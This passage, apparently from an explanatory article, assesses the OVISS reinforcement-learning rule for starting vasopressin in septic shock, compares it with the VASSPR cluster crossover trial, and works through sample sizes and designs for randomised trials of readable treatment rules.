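OVISS calls its model a rule, but clinicians cannot read it as one. The team ranked the variables by their influence on its choices, and time since shock began, SOFA score, norepinephrine dose and lactate came first. A small tree on these four might reproduce most of the advice. The team tested three readable rules instead:

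- start when lactate is above 4 mmol/L
- start when norepinephrine is above 0.7 µg/kg/min
- start when pressure is below 65 mm Hg more than 12 hours after shock began

All three threshold rules were associated with higher odds of death than clinicians' own decisions. The team set the thresholds in advance instead of fitting them to the data, so this was not a fair comparison of readable and unreadable rules. The norepinephrine threshold was also nearly twice the dose at which clinicians typically started.

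### How fragile the estimate is

Hidden reasons for treatment could produce an odds ratio of 0.81 even if the rule made no difference. The team reports an E-value, which measures how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain the whole result:

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

RR is the relative risk, inverted if it is below 1. When deaths are common, the square root of the odds ratio approximates it. Here the square root is 0.90, which inverts to 1.11 and gives E = 1.46. A hidden factor could explain the result if it made clinicians 1.46 times as likely to match the rule and divided the risk of death by 1.46. The end of the interval nearest to no effect, 0.91, gives an E of only 1.27. The data lacked the source of the infection and the time until surgeons drained or removed it, and either could plausibly have an effect of that size.

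The team also tested for false signals. For instance, it checked whether matching the rule predicted death in odd-numbered rather than even-numbered time windows, which it should not, and found no clear link. This check is weak because severe illness does not make death more likely in odd-numbered windows either, so the check would miss even strong confounding by severity.

The result also depended on design choices. When the discount factor fell from 0.99 to 0.95, the odds ratio moved to 0.91 (interval 0.79 to 1.11). The link with mortality was no longer statistically significant with 2-hour windows or with equal weights for the parts of the reward.

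In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, critical-care physician Natalie Achamallah said that OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. Prescott and colleagues cite OVISS as similar to the panel's practice. But the panel's median of 0.3 µg/kg/min is closer to the 0.37 at which OVISS clinicians started vasopressin than to the rule's 0.20.

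### VASSPR: the same question in a randomised trial

VASSPR (Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial) compared early and late vasopressin directly. Ithan Peltan of Intermountain Medical Center in Utah led it, and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* published the results on 14 October 2026. The trial randomised whole hospitals, and each used both strategies in turn. The University of Aberdeen's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Trial* page calls this design a cluster crossover. Europa Press reports that the trial ran in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho from February 2024 to July 2025.

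Both strategies are one-line rules. The hospital advised staff to add vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reached the equivalent of 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine under one strategy and 0.4 µg/kg/min under the other. HealthDay (2026) gives the results for 3,959 patients. The shares of patients given vasopressin are only for those whose treatment the strategies were most likely to change.

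| | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Given vasopressin | 68.0% | 42.7% |
| Median highest dose of other vasopressors before starting (µg/kg/min) | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| Died within 28 days | 31.8% | 33.0% |

The investigators report no reduction in mortality. Patients in both groups had a median of 29 days without kidney replacement therapy. According to Europa Press, cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too little blood, was slightly more common with the early strategy, though the investigators saw no important effect on patients' recovery. Peltan concluded that hospitals can wait to see whether a patient gets worse before starting the drug.

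HealthDay gives no confidence interval for the 1.2-point difference. If the patients were split evenly between the strategies, the margin of error would be about 2.9 points, and accounting for the grouping by hospital would widen it. The result is therefore consistent with anything from about four fewer deaths per 100 patients to nearly two more.

### What the trial means for the OVISS rule

VASSPR tested a single threshold rather than the OVISS rule, which also uses the SOFA score, lactate and time since shock began. It therefore cannot show whether the model picks the right patients for early treatment.

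The overlap is still large. The typical starting doses in the trial, 0.14 and 0.34, are close to the 0.20 under the learned rule and 0.37 among clinicians. The OVISS rule also recommends vasopressin for 87% of patients, so it differs from usual care mainly in starting the drug earlier and in nearly everyone. The trial is the better evidence on whether that helps on average, and it found no clear benefit.

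The trial does not rule out a small benefit. Taken at face value, an odds ratio of 0.81 would lower the trial's 33.0% mortality to about 28.5%, a reduction of 4.5 percentage points. But the rule raises vasopressin use by 56 points, while the early strategy raised it by only 25. If the benefit grew in proportion to use, the expected reduction in the trial would be about two points, which is within its margin of error.

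Researchers could learn more from the VASSPR records by running the OVISS model on them. Among patients for whom the model advised starting vasopressin early, chance rather than clinicians' judgement would have decided who received which strategy. If early vasopressin helped these patients and not the others, that would support the rule. But the rule advises vasopressin for so many patients that the group of others might be very small.

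### Learned policies in front of real patients

The published evaluations of the AI Clinician, the OVISS rule and the ventilator trees all rely on past records. Kalimouttou and colleagues say that randomised trials are needed before bedside use. The team plans to use its model in real clinical settings and then expand nationally, according to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*.

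Tools that recognise sepsis have advanced further in testing than policies that choose doses. Nguyen and colleagues describe a prospective study in five emergency departments, where software monitored records and remote nurses prompted staff. Compliance with the United States' required set of early sepsis treatments rose from 68.4% to 78.3%. Such a system reminds staff of care that a guideline already specifies, so its success is weak evidence that a dosing policy would work. Nguyen and colleagues describe most of the evidence on dosing as retrospective and useful mainly for generating hypotheses. They also summarise a review of 95 studies of artificial intelligence in ventilation, of which 88% were single-centre analyses of past records and 89% had a high risk of bias.

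A pilot at the Cleveland Clinic is close to what a trial of a learned rule could look like. Software in the health record randomises about 300 patients in one intensive-care unit to early or standard vasopressin. The main aim, according to FindATrial's *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock*, is to show that the software can produce two groups that start vasopressin at clearly different norepinephrine doses. The investigators set the thresholds without using a learned policy, but the same software could deliver a decision tree's advice.

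### Trials that could test a readable rule

Trials have already tested readable treatment rules that people wrote by hand. In ANDROMEDA-SHOCK-2, with 1,467 patients in its main analysis, clinicians followed a protocol that gave fluid only to patients who responded to it and started vasopressors early in those with a certain pattern of blood pressure. The trial compared patients in pairs, first on death, then on time needing organ support, then on length of hospital stay. Patients treated under the protocol did better 1.16 times as often as they did worse. In a trial in Zambia, 48.1% of patients died under a protocol that guided fluids by simple signs such as breathing rate, compared with 33% under usual care. Clinicians could not have told which protocol would help patients just by reading them.

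A learned tree could start with a silent phase, in which software runs it on current patients and hides the advice from staff. This would show whether the measurements arrive in time and how often each leaf applies. Reviewers could also look for dangerous advice, but if they found none in 300 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 1%.

To find out whether patients do better, researchers need a comparison group, and the size depends mostly on the expected difference in mortality. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5% significance level:

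patients per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the mortality rates in the two groups. The table assumes 33% mortality under usual care, as in the later-start group of VASSPR.

| Mortality with the rule | Patients needed in total |
|---|---|
| 28% | 2,650 |
| 30% | 7,500 |
| 31% | 17,100 |
| 31.8% | 47,800 |

Confirming the 1.2-point difference in VASSPR would require a trial with about twelve times as many patients. Testing a pressure target, which amounts to one split in a tree, can require as many. SPS's *Effect of Reduced Exposure to Vasopressors on 90-Day Mortality* describes a trial that assigned 2,600 patients aged 65 or over to a target of 60–65 mm Hg or to usual care. The trial found no significant reduction in deaths, and an accompanying editorial called the result indeterminate.

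A trial can enrol fewer patients if it randomises only those for whom the rule and usual care disagree. For example, if a tree changes treatment for a quarter of patients and lowers their mortality from 33% to 28%, mortality across all patients falls by 1.25 percentage points. A trial that randomised everyone would need about 44,000 patients. A trial that randomised only the affected quarter would need 2,650, from about 10,600 screened. This design is easier to use with a tree than with a neural network, because the leaf where the tree and usual care disagree can serve as the entry criterion.

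If individual patients are randomised, the same doctors treat both groups and may apply the rule's advice to patients who are not meant to get it. Randomising hospitals avoids this but needs more patients, because patients in the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes. Suppose each hospital contributes 150 patients per period and 1% of the variation in outcomes lies between hospitals. If each hospital used only one strategy, the sample would grow from 2,650 patients by a factor of 1 + 149 × 0.01 = 2.49, to about 6,600 patients in 44 hospitals. If each hospital used both strategies in turn, and 0.8 percentage points of that 1% persisted from one period to the next, the factor would fall to 1.29 and the trial would need about 3,400 patients in 12 hospitals.

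A trial can also have hospitals adopt a rule one after another in random order. Prescott and colleagues cite one with 60,055 patients, in which an electronic sepsis alert with staff training and feedback lowered deaths in hospital within 90 days by 15%. Care may improve over time for other reasons, so the analysis has to separate the effect of the rule from that trend.

These designs test a tree as a whole. To learn which of its repeated decisions help, researchers would have to randomise each patient again at every decision. With two decisions and two options each, a quarter of patients follow any one sequence, so detecting the same five-point difference between two sequences would take about 5,300 patients. With six decisions, it would take about 85,000. As in off-policy evaluation, fewer patients match a given sequence as decisions are added, but here the researchers know the probability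 of each treatment because they set it.

Clinicians will also override a rule they distrust. If they followed the tree in only 60% of the cases where it disagreed with them, a five-point benefit would shrink to three points, and the trial would need 7,500 patients instead of 2,650.
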